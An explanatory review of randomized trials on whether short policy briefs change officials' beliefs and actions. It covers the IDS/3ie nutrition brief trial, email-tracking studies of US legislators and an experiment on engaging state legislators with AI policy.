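# Do short policy briefs change officials' beliefs? The experimental evidence and what it implies for briefings on AI risk

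## What a policy brief is and how its effect is tested

A policy brief is a short, non-technical document that summarizes the evidence on one policy question for people who make or influence decisions, mostly elected politicians, their staff, civil servants and advisers. Think tanks, universities, research institutes, government agencies and international bodies such as the World Health Organization write briefs. *Should think tanks write policy briefs?* (On Think Tanks, 2012) cites a survey in which 80% of think tanks across Latin America, Africa and Asia produced some form of brief. These organizations hope that reading a brief will change what officials think about a question and then what they decide. Researchers began testing this with randomized trials only around 2010.

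Organizations use "policy brief", "evidence summary", "briefing note", "evidence brief" and "plain language summary" for overlapping formats. An evidence summary condenses a systematic review, which gathers and appraises all the research on a question. Petkovic, Welch and colleagues (2018), in *Do evidence summaries increase health policy‐makers' use of evidence from systematic reviews?*, explain that a summary usually covers a single review, while a policy brief often draws on several sources and adds local context or costs. A one-pager is a brief cut to a single page. It can stand alone or be the first page of a longer document, as in the 1:3:25 format, which has one page of main messages, a three-page summary and a 25-page report.

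Advice on how to write a policy brief is plentiful and inconsistent. *Guidelines and recommendations for preparing policy briefs from research into policy-making* (Derstroff, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) covers 67 guides. Of the 52 that give a length, 25 recommend two to eight pages and five recommend fewer than two. Of all 67, 57 call for the brief to include recommendations, but only 26 discuss a section on methods, and only four mention checking whether the brief had any effect. Some treat a brief as a neutral digest of evidence and others as a piece of advocacy. A trial of a policy brief therefore tests one particular document, and its result may not carry over to other kinds of brief.

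### From receipt to policy

Most briefs rest on an assumed chain of cause and effect, which Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues (2012) set out in *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?* as part of a trial for the Institute of Development Studies (IDS) in Britain and the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie). The brief reaches someone who reads it and comes to hold a belief that matches the evidence. That belief leads to an action that suits the reader's job, and if the moment is right, some of those actions change a policy. People drop out at each step, so if, hypothetically, 300 of 1,000 officials read a brief, a fifth of those readers change their minds and a tenth of those persuaded act, the brief has produced six actions.

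Each step can fail for a different reason. Busy people throw documents away based on the title, the sender or the layout. Those who read them may interpret the evidence to fit what they already think, and later remember only the parts they agreed with. A persuaded official may have no authority over the matter, or no opportunity to use it.

Readers can also skip steps between receiving a brief and acting on it. An official may forward a brief without reading it, or read it, disbelieve it and forward it anyway. Someone who misunderstands the message can act on the misunderstanding, and someone who rejects it may look for other research. *Passing on the Hot Potato*, by the IDS and 3ie researchers Beynon, Gaarder and colleagues (2012), warned that some of these routes could subvert the brief's purpose. Forwarding keeps a brief in circulation, as its authors want, but it is poor evidence that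 anyone believed it.

*When the messenger is more important than the message*, an experiment in francophone Africa, distinguishes three uses of research: conceptual use, where people come to understand an issue better; instrumental use, where they change a practice or an opinion; and symbolic use, where they cite research to legitimize a choice. An official who has already decided may quote a brief in a speech to justify the decision, and this will look like influence to the brief's writers. They may also miss real influence, because a brief that confirms an existing policy may strengthen an official's resolve to keep it without any visible change.

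Some practitioners think the whole chain is the wrong thing to test, because nobody sensible relies on a brief alone. They see a brief as something to hand over after a conversation, and On Think Tanks called it "a piece of paper" that is unlikely to have an impact by itself. Beynon and colleagues accepted much of this, but replied that organizations still put briefs on their websites and send them out, where people read them without any conversation. That seems a fair defence of the experiment, though even if it found that a brief had no effect by email, the brief might still be useful in a meeting.

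### Why asking officials is not enough

The cheapest way to find out whether briefs work is to ask the people who receive them. Beynon and colleagues describe two surveys that did this, with opposite results. In one, by the Overseas Development Institute, a London think tank, and the science news site SciDev.Net, 79% of respondents said that briefs were valuable communication tools, although critics objected that some of the questions were leading. In the other, respondents from policy communities in Africa, Latin America and Asia put briefs among the least useful sources of information, below in-person events and advice from individual experts.

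Even a perfectly neutral survey of whether officials found a brief useful would not show whether it changed their decisions, since they can find it useful and still decide as they would have without it. Comparing readers with non-readers does not isolate the brief's effect either, because those who chose to read it were probably already more interested in the subject or more sympathetic to the sender.

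Random assignment removes that problem. The researcher draws lots, sends the brief to one group and withholds it from another. Because chance decides who is in each group, the groups should be alike on average in party, interest and prior belief. If they later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from the brief. A trial may have several treatment arms, which are groups that each receive a different version. The control group may get nothing or a placebo brief on an unrelated subject. In the IDS and 3ie trial, the control group read a brief on the Millennium Development Goals while the others read about agriculture and child nutrition. People often behave differently when they know they are being studied, and the placebo ensures that this affects every group.

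Randomization makes the groups within a trial comparable, but it doesn't make the participants representative of officials. Many "policymaker" trials recruit volunteers, few of whom hold office.

### Four kinds of outcome

Trials in this field measure four quite different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

Engagement means opening an email, clicking a link or downloading a file. Software records it, so participants can't exaggerate it, but a click doesn't show who in the office clicked or whether they read the brief. Stated belief is what a person says they think after reading the brief, ideally compared with what they said before. Beynon and colleagues asked participants whether a given farming programme improves children's nutrition (yes, sometimes, no, don't know) and how strong the evidence for it was.

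Stated intention is what people say they will do. Saying so takes little effort, and people often don't follow through. Of the 20 participants in the IDS and 3ie trial who said they would commission new research, only four said a week later that they had, and this result was also self-reported.

Observed action is something a researcher can check without asking the official, such as a vote, a bill or a budget line. Nduku, Ategeka and colleagues (2024), in *Protocol*, the published plan for a review of the field, give the example of an experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors. The researchers invited half of them to a session on evidence about reminder letters to taxpayers, then checked 15 to 24 months later which municipalities had adopted the policy. Observed action is much closer to what a brief's author cares about, but data on it are slow and expensive to collect, which is one reason there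 are so few.

### Reading the numbers

Studies usually report results as differences between shares, and percentage points are easy to confuse with percent. If 2% of the control group cosponsor a bill and 3% of the treated group do, the brief has raised cosponsorship by one percentage point, or by 50 percent. Both figures are correct, but press releases tend to report the larger one.

The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being offered the material, including on people who ignored it. Suppose a campaign sends a brief to 1,000 officials, 200 read it, and 20 of those readers change their minds because of it. The intention-to-treat effect is two percentage points, and the effect among readers is ten. The smaller number is the relevant one for an organization deciding whether to send a brief, because the organization cannot make officials read it.

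Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For two equal groups of *n* people, the smallest difference that meets this standard is roughly

$$2.8 \times \sqrt{2/n}$$

standard deviations, a standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely answers spread around their average. With 100 people in each group, that comes to 0.4 standard deviations, the figure Beynon and colleagues give. They reckoned that on a belief scale from 0 to 5, a sample of 200 would pick up a shift of 0.4 to 0.7 points and would probably miss anything smaller.

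Effects are much harder to detect when many recipients don't read the brief. If a brief shifts its readers' beliefs by 0.4 standard deviations but only a fifth of recipients read it, the average effect across all recipients drops to 0.08, and the trial needs about 2,450 people in each group instead of 100. The US Congress has only 535 members, so even a well-run trial on a single legislature is unlikely to detect a modest effect. A result of "no significant effect" in such a trial often means that the trial was too small to detect one.

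Finally, participants tend to give the answer the researcher seems to want. If a brief changes no minds, but its readers guess the purpose of the study and raise their answers by 0.3 points, the researchers will measure an effect of 0.3 points. Beynon and colleagues checked for a related problem, boasting, by asking participants whether they knew the work of several nutrition experts, one of whom the researchers had invented. Between 3% and 6% of each group claimed to know the invented expert's work. A placebo brief cancels the bias that comes from taking part in a study, but not the bias that comes from having just read a document on the subject of the questions. This is a strong reason to prefer observed action where researchers can measure it.

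### How few trials there are

There is far more activity in this field than testing of it. Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues searched for organizations that try to bring research and policy together. According to Nduku and colleagues, the search found 1,923 initiatives at 513 organizations, and many of the initiatives had not been evaluated. The William T. Grant Foundation's *A Living Evidence Map* describes a continuously updated catalogue of 940 studies on the use of evidence. Relatively few of them test cause and effect, and even fewer trace effects through to final outcomes.

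Trials of short documents are especially scarce. Petkovic and colleagues screened 10,113 references on summaries for health policymakers and found six randomized trials. Two compared layouts for a table of results. A third gave a panel of 77 health professionals in Kenya either full systematic reviews or shorter versions, and a fourth emailed public health departments in Canada links to reviews and their summaries. The remaining two, the IDS and 3ie trial and one that Brownson and colleagues published in 2011, tested policy briefs proper.

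Brownson's team gave 291 US state officials (legislators, legislative staff and executive administrators) one of four versions of a brief on breast cancer screening. The versions led with either statistics or personal stories, and used either state or local data. Legislators said they were most likely to use the version with state-level statistics, rating it 4.1 out of 5. Staff gave the same version 2.5, their lowest score. This difference is a reason not to write for "policymakers" as if they were one audience. But because every participant received a brief on screening, the trial could not show whether any version changed officials' beliefs.

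The same difficulty affects the main result of the review by Petkovic and colleagues, which found "little to no difference" in the use of evidence and in knowledge or beliefs. Most of the six trials compared one format with another, so they cannot show whether either works better than no document. In the one trial that counted policies, Canadian health departments that received the targeted emails increased their number of evidence-based policies and programmes by 1.67, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.37 to 2.97. Their reported use of research in decisions did not rise. The trial split 108 departments into three groups and measured more than one outcome, so the increase could be due to chance, but it is still some evidence against the claim that such material never affects action.

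A newer and broader review, *What works to increase the use of evidence for policy decision-making* (Nduku, Stevenson and colleagues, 2025), reached broadly similar conclusions. It covers training, research partnerships and other methods as well as briefs, and its search was updated in January 2023. It includes 18 evaluations with a comparison good enough to support causal claims. Studies of making evidence more accessible, the category that includes briefs, suggested small positive effects, but most findings rested on one or two studies. Nduku and colleagues also write in their summary that "research briefs alone rarely change beliefs". That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is thin, and in the IDS and 3ie trial the brief did lead some people with no prior opinion to form one.

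*Appendix B*, a table of ways to communicate evidence published by Britain's Food Standards Agency, goes further and rates briefs "non-effective" based on the available literature. The trials in these reviews don't justify such a firm conclusion, because a study with 100 people in each group would miss a real effect of 0.2 standard deviations about 70% of the time.

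## The first randomized trial of a policy brief

In the summer of 2011, 3ie asked IDS to help design a new series of briefs, *Evidence Matters*, and researchers at the two organizations used the first issue for an experiment. Unlike the trial by Brownson's team, theirs had a placebo group, and it seems to have been the first trial of a policy brief to include one. Beynon and colleagues published the full report in 2012. *What is the impact of a policy brief?* (Masset, Gaarder and colleagues, 2013), a journal article by the same four researchers, concluded that the brief had helped some readers form an opinion, but that there was no evidence of a change in prior beliefs. That conclusion is accurate, though it is easy to read too much into the lack of evidence for a change in prior beliefs.

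### The brief and its readers

The brief summarized a systematic review of farm programmes meant to improve children's nutrition in developing countries. The programmes included home gardens, fisheries, dairy farming and biofortification, which means raising the vitamin and mineral content of staple crops. The reviewers concluded that families produced and ate more of the promoted foods, and they found some evidence that families took in more vitamin A. They found little or no improvement in children's nutritional status, but the studies were few and mostly too weak to settle the question. This is an awkward message for a brief because it leaves open whether the programmes work.

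The researchers randomly assigned 807 participants to four groups and emailed each group a link to a different document:

- a placebo brief on the Millennium Development Goals
- the three-page nutrition brief by itself
- the nutrition brief plus an opinion piece by Lawrence Haddad, the director of IDS and a co-author of the review
- the nutrition brief plus the same opinion piece, credited to an unnamed IDS research fellow

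The two opinion pieces had identical text, so any difference in response between those groups comes from Haddad's name. The researchers included them because Jones and Walsh of the Overseas Development Institute had recommended in 2008 that a brief have a credible messenger and state its author's opinion.

Beynon and colleagues recruited participants by emailing more than 75,000 people, most of them subscribers to IDS information services, and offering a chance to win £100. About 1% signed up. Four in five of those who did had a master's degree or doctorate, and three-quarters dealt with agriculture or nutrition at work. About 60% worked for aid organizations or NGOs and another 20% in academia, so few can have been government officials. Half rated their influence on government decisions about agriculture and nutrition at 2 or less on a scale from 0 to 10.

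Participants answered questions before reading, immediately afterwards, a week later and three months later. They rated the strength of the evidence for each type of programme from 1 (weak) to 4 (very strong), and said whether that type of programme works. The researchers scored the second answer as 1 (no), 2 (sometimes) or 3 (yes), and counted "don't know" as having no opinion. Based on their own reading of the review, the researchers rated the evidence 1 for biofortification and 2 for home gardens, and rated effectiveness 2 for both.

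### New opinions and old ones

The brief's clearest effect was on whether people had an opinion. Compared with the placebo, it raised the share of participants with a view on the strength of the evidence by 27 percentage points for biofortification, 20 for small fisheries and 17 for home gardens. The 11-point increase for dairy farming could be due to chance. For biofortification alone, the brief also raised the share with a view on whether the programme works, by 22 points.

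The researchers also asked about three policies the brief didn't cover: breastfeeding, deworming and conditional cash transfers (payments to families who meet requirements such as sending children to school). Opinions on these did not shift, so it is unlikely that readers simply felt obliged to have more opinions about nutrition after reading a brief on it.

People's beliefs depended on whether they already had an opinion beforehand. The table gives the average ratings before and immediately after the brief, next to the researchers' own reading of the evidence.

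| | No opinion before | Opinion before | Researchers' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for biofortification (1–4) | 1.9 | 2.7 → 2.4 | 1 |
| Evidence for home gardens (1–4) | 2.0 | 2.9 → 2.6 | 2 |
| Biofortification works (1–3) | 2.3 | 2.6 → 2.5 | 2 |
| Home gardens work (1–3) | 2.5 | 2.8 → 2.7 | 2 |

People who formed their first opinion during the trial were more cautious than those who already had one, and their ratings of the evidence were closer to the researchers'. On biofortification, though, they still rated the evidence almost a point higher than the researchers did. People with existing opinions moved toward the researchers' ratings on all four questions, but not far. On home gardens, they moved about a third of the way.

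Ratings fell by 0.3 points among people with existing opinions, yet Masset and colleagues reported no evidence of a change. This is partly because the transition figures have no separate line for the placebo group, so they don't show how much ratings would have fallen without the brief. The researchers did compare average ratings across groups, and the evidence rating for biofortification fell by between 0.44 and 0.67 points more among people who received the nutrition brief than among the placebo group. But this average can fall without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 50 of 100 readers start with an opinion and rate the evidence at 2.7. If they all keep that rating, but another 35 readers form an opinion and rate the evidence at 1.9, the average drops to about 2.4. According to a World Bank blog post on the journal article, people who had expressed no opinion beforehand drove the limited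 change in beliefs about biofortification.

Measuring change in existing opinions requires people who had an opinion before reading, and the trial had few of them. Of the 412 who answered immediately afterwards, 49% had started with a view on the evidence for biofortification, or roughly 150 people who received the nutrition brief and 50 who received the placebo. A comparison of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.46 standard deviations or more. If ratings have a standard deviation of around one point, the trial could easily have missed a true fall of 0.3 points. The researchers therefore found no reliable change in existing beliefs, but they could not rule out a modest one. The change of 27 percentage points in the share of people with an opinion was much easier to detect because it was large and the comparison used the whole sample.

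Enrique Mendizabal, the founder of On Think Tanks, didn't think these findings needed a trial. In *A policy brief is a piece of paper. It doesn’t DO anything* (On Think Tanks, 2012), he argued that someone who knows nothing about a subject will naturally adopt the view in the first document they read, and that briefs are meant for informed people. He has a point that the direction of the effect was predictable, but few people could have guessed its size. Many readers have no view yet on a new subject, and helping them form a cautious one may be most of what a brief can achieve.

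### Why readers kept their beliefs

Beynon and colleagues expected people who already believed in the programmes to dismiss the brief. Instead, participants who had called the evidence for home gardens very strong rated the brief's argument about half a point more convincing, on a five-point scale, than those who had been less sure. But these believers mostly kept the belief that the brief contradicted.

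One possible reason is that they didn't notice the contradiction. The researchers interviewed five people who had held on to an overly favourable view of the programmes. Two worked in other fields and barely remembered the brief. Another two worked on agriculture or nutrition and remembered it better, but hadn't realized that it was more cautious than they were. Only the fifth saw the disagreement. He had formed his view through experience, and he thought the brief showed a lack of data rather than a lack of effect.

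His argument is reasonable. The researchers call a belief "evidence-accurate" if it matches the review, and the review could only cover the studies available at the time. A later systematic review, *Review of the Impact Pathways of Biofortified Foods and Food Products*, found evidence that biofortified crops, mainly orange sweet potato, improved vitamin and mineral status in farming households. Optimism about biofortification in 2011 was therefore not foolish, although the earlier review measured growth, which is a different outcome.

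In the trial, people with existing opinions lowered their ratings on average on every question in the table above. Some popular accounts of the trial suggest instead that contrary evidence made people cling to their beliefs. Chapoy (2012), in *What makes a policy brief stick?*, wrote that people hold a belief "even more fiercely" when evidence contradicts it, but she was citing earlier psychology research.

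Many readers also took away the wrong message or hardly any. The researchers sorted 90 participants' answers to a question about the brief's main point by theme. The most common answer, from 28 people, was that policymakers should insist on proper evaluation before funding a programme, which was a fair summary. But 26 mentioned child malnutrition in general terms, and some answers just copied the opening line. The policy message on the brief's first page was that biofortification can help but "is not yet a proven solution". Eight people repeated this correctly and eight got it wrong.

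Beynon and colleagues attributed the weak effect on beliefs partly to the brief itself, which had several nuanced messages about inconclusive evidence. They thought a brief with a clear finding and a definite recommendation might do better. That is plausible, but they had no such brief for comparison.

### Sharing the brief and acting on it

Immediately after reading, participants said whether they intended to take any of eleven actions. Their intentions were stronger for actions that took less effort. On a scale where 1 means no, 2 maybe and 3 yes, the average was 2.39 for telling someone about the message and 2.30 for sending the brief on, compared with 1.67 for changing a policy or practice, 1.54 for commissioning research and 1.48 for writing a blog post or article, which was the lowest of the eleven.

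People were also more likely to follow through on the easy actions. A week later, 84 of the 141 participants who had intended to tell someone about the message said they had done so, as did 74 of the 138 who had intended to send the brief on. Of the 26 who had intended to change a policy or practice, nine said they had. After three months, seven of the 18 of them still in the study said they had.

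These nine people are poor evidence that the brief changed anything, because the placebo group reported changing policies just as often. After a week, the average score for that action was 1.26 in the nutrition group and 1.27 in the placebo group. Scores for sharing were slightly higher in the nutrition group, but the difference could be due to chance. The only clear difference was that the placebo group was more likely to have looked for other research on the topic of their brief. Beynon and colleagues suggested this was because the placebo was less conclusive and left people curious.

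In the earlier survey of intentions, the report lists six of the eleven differences between the nutrition brief and the placebo as statistically significant. However, the test statistics are about twice the size implied by the reported averages, standard deviations and group sizes, which would happen if the analysis counted each participant four times. With test statistics recalculated from those figures, only the difference in intending to tell someone is significant at the 5% level, and one such result in eleven comparisons is not surprising. The placebo group was also answering about a document on a different subject, the Millennium Development Goals, so even a real difference might only mean that nutrition is easier to talk about.

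The interviews show more clearly what sharing and acting involved. One participant forwarded the brief to 22 colleagues who also wrote policy briefs, because he thought it was a good model. A researcher in Nigeria who worked with the country's agriculture ministry used the brief to adapt the ministry's evaluation methods, which is probably as close as the trial came to influencing a government. The director of an NGO in Malawi used it to help develop a new way of giving children biofortified food, and someone at another small NGO was so interested that biofortification looked likely to become a major theme of its work. These last two cases are successes if the aim was to prompt action, but the readers seem to have taken biofortification as a promising idea when the brief's message was that it remained unproven.

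The researchers describe four completed changes in detail, all of which the interviewees could make without anyone's permission. Three other interviewees wanted to make larger changes, such as to their organization's nutrition policy, but ran into bureaucracy, entrenched attitudes and fixed programme cycles.

### Did the named expert make a difference?

Opinion pieces had no detectable effect on beliefs, with or without Haddad's name. The three versions of the nutrition brief moved opinions by similar amounts, and the differences between them were well within what chance could produce. The researchers did report an effect on sharing, which became one of the trial's best-known results. IDS's *Exploring the impact of research communications* lists as a key finding that messengers matter for what people intend to do, and Fisher's *Can a policy brief be an effective tool for policy influence?*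 (2012) describes a "Haddad effect" on certain actions but not on beliefs.

In the web copy of the report, the column headings in the main action tables appear to be in the wrong order. As printed, the tables show opinion pieces having their largest effect on people's intention to write a blog post. The text never mentions this result, and it would be surprising given that blogging was the least popular action. The figures below follow the order of headings in a later table, which agrees with the text. They show how much higher each group scored than the placebo group on scales that run up to 3.

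| | Brief only | Brief with unnamed opinion | Brief with Haddad's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended to send it on | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Intended to tell someone | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Had sent it on after a week | −0.12 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Had told someone after a week | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Had sent it on after three months | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Had told someone after three months | −0.01 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

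Haddad's version has the highest score in every row, which is suggestive, although the rows are not independent because the same people appear in several of them. The effect of his name is the difference between his version and the unnamed one. For intending to send the brief on, that difference is 0.22 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.16, so it could easily be chance. The researchers called this a clear authority effect because Haddad's version differed significantly from the placebo and the unnamed version did not, but that doesn't show that the two versions differed from each other. For intending to tell someone, the unnamed opinion scored almost as high as the named one. If anything increased sharing, it was probably the presence of an opinion, and Haddad's name may have added a little.

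Other evidence also calls for caution. In March 2012, On Think Tanks reported on a seminar where the researchers presented their first results, and described Haddad's effect as statistically insignificant both for changing opinions and for passing the brief on. By August the effect on sharing was a headline finding, so it may depend on how one analyses the data. The effect on completed actions also disappeared when the researchers took into account how convincing people had found the brief. They took this to mean that people shared the brief because the opinion piece made it more convincing. Yet after three months the unnamed version had raised the convincingness rating by 0.30 points, the same as Haddad's.

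However, the trial wasn't a strong test of authority, since only about a fifth of participants had heard of Haddad. The researchers interviewed seven people who had received his version. Three didn't know of him, and two of those couldn't remember the opinion piece. Two of the other four thought his name had affected how they read the brief. A better-known messenger might have had a larger effect. Later trials have tested senders more directly. In one, *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption* (García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues, 2024), rival think tanks sent policymakers identical information.

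Beynon and colleagues advised organizations to include an opinion piece by a recognized expert because they thought it had some benefits and did no harm. This is reasonable advice for getting a brief passed around, but it is less useful for changing beliefs. Mendizabal pointed out that the trial had no group that read only the opinion piece, so nobody can tell whether the brief added anything to its effect.

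### Gender and self-rated influence

Women reported weaker intentions to act than men on most of the eleven actions, and found the briefs less convincing by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The gap in intentions was somewhat wider than the gap in completed actions, so part of it may be that women were more careful about what they promised. Beynon and colleagues checked whether men were boasting more, but men were no more likely to claim to know the work of the invented nutrition expert. They also suggested that the brief's style might appeal less to women, or that women might face more resistance when sharing information at work. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations. The analysis also included people who received the placebo, so the gap isn't specific to the nutrition brief.

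People who thought they had influence over local government reported taking more of the actions, including reviewing policies and telling others about the brief. Those who claimed influence over central government were more likely to intend to send the brief on, but their other intentions were no stronger than anyone else's. The researchers suggested that people near the centre may absorb a fact and repeat it in meetings without remembering where it came from, which the survey would have missed. Chapoy concluded that targeting "movers and shakers" could be worthwhile. Self-ratings are weak evidence for this, because people who overstate their influence may well overstate their actions too. The researchers also noted that the scale may measure a general belief that one's actions make a difference.

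### How much weight the trial can bear

The trial's biggest weakness is that most participants dropped out. Of the 807 who enrolled, 412 answered the survey immediately after reading, 262 answered a week later and 233 after three months. Similar shares of each group (27% to 32%) stayed to the end, so the comparisons between groups are probably sound. But too few people answered all four surveys to show whether changes in belief lasted. The researchers blamed the dropout on holidays in the northern summer, spam filters and confusion between one questionnaire and the next. In interviews, several people who had dropped out said they had never seen the later invitation.

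The people who remained were more educated and more likely to work on agriculture or nutrition than those who left. Beynon and colleagues thought this could bias the results in either direction. Specialists may be harder to persuade, in which case the trial understates the effect of a brief, but people who volunteer for a study of research communication may be unusually open to research. They also pointed out that people outside the trial choose whether to read briefs too. This answers the concern better for an organization that puts briefs on its website than for a campaign that wants to reach a minister who never asked for one. Because everyone in the trial had agreed in advance to read a document, the trial provides little evidence about whether officials would open a brief, although Masset and colleagues described reading and understanding as part of the step they were studying.

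Participants reported all the actions themselves, and the researchers could not check most of them, unlike in later trials that track votes and policies. The researchers were somewhat reassured that people claimed fewer of the difficult actions, and interviews revealed cases of under-reporting but none of exaggeration. They also acknowledged that asking about intentions first may have encouraged people to act or to say that they had.

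Mendizabal thought these limits were too serious for anyone to rely on the results. He also objected to the £28,500 that 3ie had paid IDS, which he reckoned could have employed a good communications specialist at a think tank in a developing country for a year. Kirsty Newman, another specialist in the use of research, replied that many organizations still treat publishing a brief as the end of their communication plan, and that the trial gave them a reason to do more. Beynon and colleagues recommended a few well-chosen randomized trials, rather than one for every brief, that could guide how organizations spend the large sums they put into communicating research.

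Mendizabal's most useful criticism was that hardly anyone has a political stake in home gardens. He would have preferred a test on free trade, mining or water privatization, where people's values are involved. If readers rarely gave up their opinions about home gardens, they are unlikely to be more flexible about privatization, so the trial probably overstates what a brief can do in a political dispute.

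## Getting officials to open and read a brief

Unlike the volunteers in the nutrition trial, officials who receive an unrequested brief have not promised to read it, and most never look at it. Dodson, Parks and colleagues (2024), in *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, cite a 2002 survey in which policymakers said they read in detail 27% of the material they received and never got to 35%.

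Records of what officials do with their email are more discouraging. For *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (2022), Purtle, Nelson and colleagues emailed 6,509 US state legislators, almost nine in ten of those in office, a link to a one-page brief on child maltreatment and other childhood traumas in March 2021. Tracking software recorded that 1,220 offices (18.7%) opened the email and 208 (3.2%) clicked on the brief. Sixteen asked for the consultation the email offered. A second email two weeks later drew fewer opens (1,089) and clicks (142), but slightly more consultation requests (22).

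Losses on this scale make it almost impossible to test an emailed brief by measuring beliefs. In the earlier example, where a fifth of recipients read the brief, a trial needed about 2,450 people in each group. If only 3.2% read it, the same trial would need about 96,000 in each group, but the United States has only 7,383 state legislators. Purtle and colleagues counted opens and clicks instead, because few legislators answer surveys and a brief can't inform anyone who never looks at it.

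### What the software records

To record opens, the sender puts an invisible one-pixel image in the email. When someone views the message, their email program downloads the image from the sender's server, which logs the download. Some programs block images, which hides real opens, and others download every image automatically, which registers opens that never happened. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, a 2025 trial of emails about preparing for disasters, allowed for these errors in deciding how small a difference in opens was worth taking seriously. Clicks are somewhat more reliable because each recipient gets a unique link, although security settings can interfere with click tracking too.

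Registering for an event or attending it takes more time than clicking, so it is better evidence of interest. Attendance can also be part of what researchers are testing, as when they invited Brazilian mayors to a session on taxpayer letters.

None of these measures shows that anyone agreed with the message. A legislator may click on a brief because they distrust the sender and want to know what it is doing, and a staff member may click because their job includes filing material on the subject. The same is true of the clicks researchers counted when rival Spanish think tanks sent identical information.

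Clicks can also understate what people learned. In the trial by Purtle and colleagues, roughly 1,000 offices opened the first email without clicking on the brief, but some of those readers may have picked up the main point from the email's summary of the evidence. The researchers advise putting the most important message in the body of the email, which seems sensible given that there was only about one click for every six opens.

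### Emailing state legislators about AI

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested what makes legislators engage with AI policy. They ran the experiment in late 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT. With a non-partisan AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly all of those in the country. Each office received one of three kinds of message:

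- a story, for example about the wrongful arrest of a man named Robert Williams because of facial recognition
- expert information, meaning neutral facts about AI with a fact sheet
- background on the think tank with a link to its website, which served as the control

Each message came in two versions, making six emails in all. One version emphasized economic and geopolitical competition, such as US-China rivalry, and the other emphasized AI's social and ethical implications. The emails also included an invitation for legislators to attend a webinar on AI that December. The researchers measured engagement by whether an office clicked through to the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

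Expert information increased engagement by 28% compared with the control, and stories increased it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff had expected expertise to matter more in such a technical field, and were surprised that stories worked just as well. The six-point gap could be due to chance, so it is not a reason to prefer stories.

The abstract and Schiff and Schiff's summary for the London School of Economics give only these relative increases, and their practical size depends on how many control offices engaged. If 3.2% did, matching the click rate for the first email about childhood trauma, a 34% increase would bring that to 4.3%, or about 26 more of the roughly 2,400 offices that received a story. If 15% did, the same increase would mean about 124 more offices. Either gain would be worth having, since rewriting an email takes little effort. But at the lower rate, more than 95% of the offices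 would still have ignored the story.

The choice of control also makes the other two messages look more effective. Legislators who received the control email could click through to a think tank's website, while the others could read about an arrest or look up facts about AI. The increases therefore show that legislators would rather read about AI than about the organization writing to them, but not that a story or a fact sheet works better than, say, a two-paragraph summary of a proposed bill.

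The competition and ethics versions did equally well, and this was true in both parties. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more. So did offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI, which suggests that novelty was part of the appeal. AI is much more familiar now, so the same emails might get a different response.

Schiff and Schiff never asked legislators what they believed about AI, before or after the emails, so they did not measure persuasion, although their summary says stories were "at least as persuasive as expert information". Someone who clicks on the story of a wrongful arrest may only want to know what happened.

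### Stories and statistics

Officials who rate briefs favor stories less than the click figures might suggest. In the trial by Brownson's team, legislators said they were most likely to use the version that led with state-level statistics. *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers* (2020) reports that participants found all four versions understandable and credible but differed over how useful they were.

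Dodson and colleagues ran a similar trial with local government in early 2022. They invited 7,950 elected officials, including mayors, councillors and county commissioners, and 331 completed the survey. Each saw one of four briefs on how zoning rules could reduce obesity. The first was a conventional summary in plain language. The second presented risks with simple comparisons and graphics. The third told a story about people in similar situations, one living in an area zoned only for single-family houses and the other in a mixed-use area. The fourth combined the story with the risk graphics.

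Across all four versions, 87% of participants found their brief easy to understand, 77% found it believable and 42% said they were likely to use it. These ratings did not differ clearly between versions. Similar shares of readers said that the story (72%) and the conventional summary (73%) held their attention. But 59% of those who read the conventional summary agreed that it gave local governments a strong reason to act, compared with 32% of those who read the story. This was the only one of seven ratings that clearly differed between versions, but the gap is too large to dismiss easily as luck (*p* = 0.004).

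The researchers still saw a use for stories early in a campaign, when the goal is to raise awareness, because more readers of the story said it had affected them emotionally (39%, against 26% for the conventional summary). That difference could easily be due to chance. Participants had also already opened the survey when they saw the briefs, so the trial couldn't show whether a story would get more people to open a brief.

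Stories can also have opposite effects on different readers. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) tested how stories affected state legislators' support for early childcare policies. According to Purtle and colleagues' summary, fictional stories about people affected by the issue increased support among Democrats and reduced it among Republicans. An organization that chose its message by click rate alone could therefore pick a story that gets many Republican offices to click but makes them less likely to back the policy. Schiff and Schiff found equal engagement in both parties, but their data can't show whether stories about AI moved the parties' support in opposite directions.

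### Local figures

Advice to use local data rests largely on what officials say they want. In the survey by Dodson and colleagues, 92% said that data on their own area were important in deciding what to work on. Their odds of saying they would use the brief were about seven times those of other participants, and the researchers recommend including local data wherever possible. However, only about 25 participants rated local data as less than important, so the estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 53). More importantly, the trial didn't vary whether a brief contained local data. People who call local data important may simply be more positive about evidence in general.

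Purtle and colleagues emailed one group of legislators national figures on childhood trauma, another group figures for their own state, and a third group state figures along with estimates of what child maltreatment cost the state's public services. The subject line of each email reflected its contents.

| | Opened first email | Opened second email | Clicked in first email | Clicked in second email |
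|---|---|---|---|---|
| National figures | 18.5% | 15.2% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| State figures | 14.9% | 16.1% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| State figures and costs | 22.8% | 20.9% | 3.3% | 2.1% |

State figures alone did not help. Republicans were less likely to open the first email when it had state figures than when it had national ones (11.3% against 17.8%), which the researchers had not expected and could not explain. Adding cost estimates to the state figures raised opens, probably because the subject line then included the words "economic impact", but it did not make people more likely to click through to the brief.

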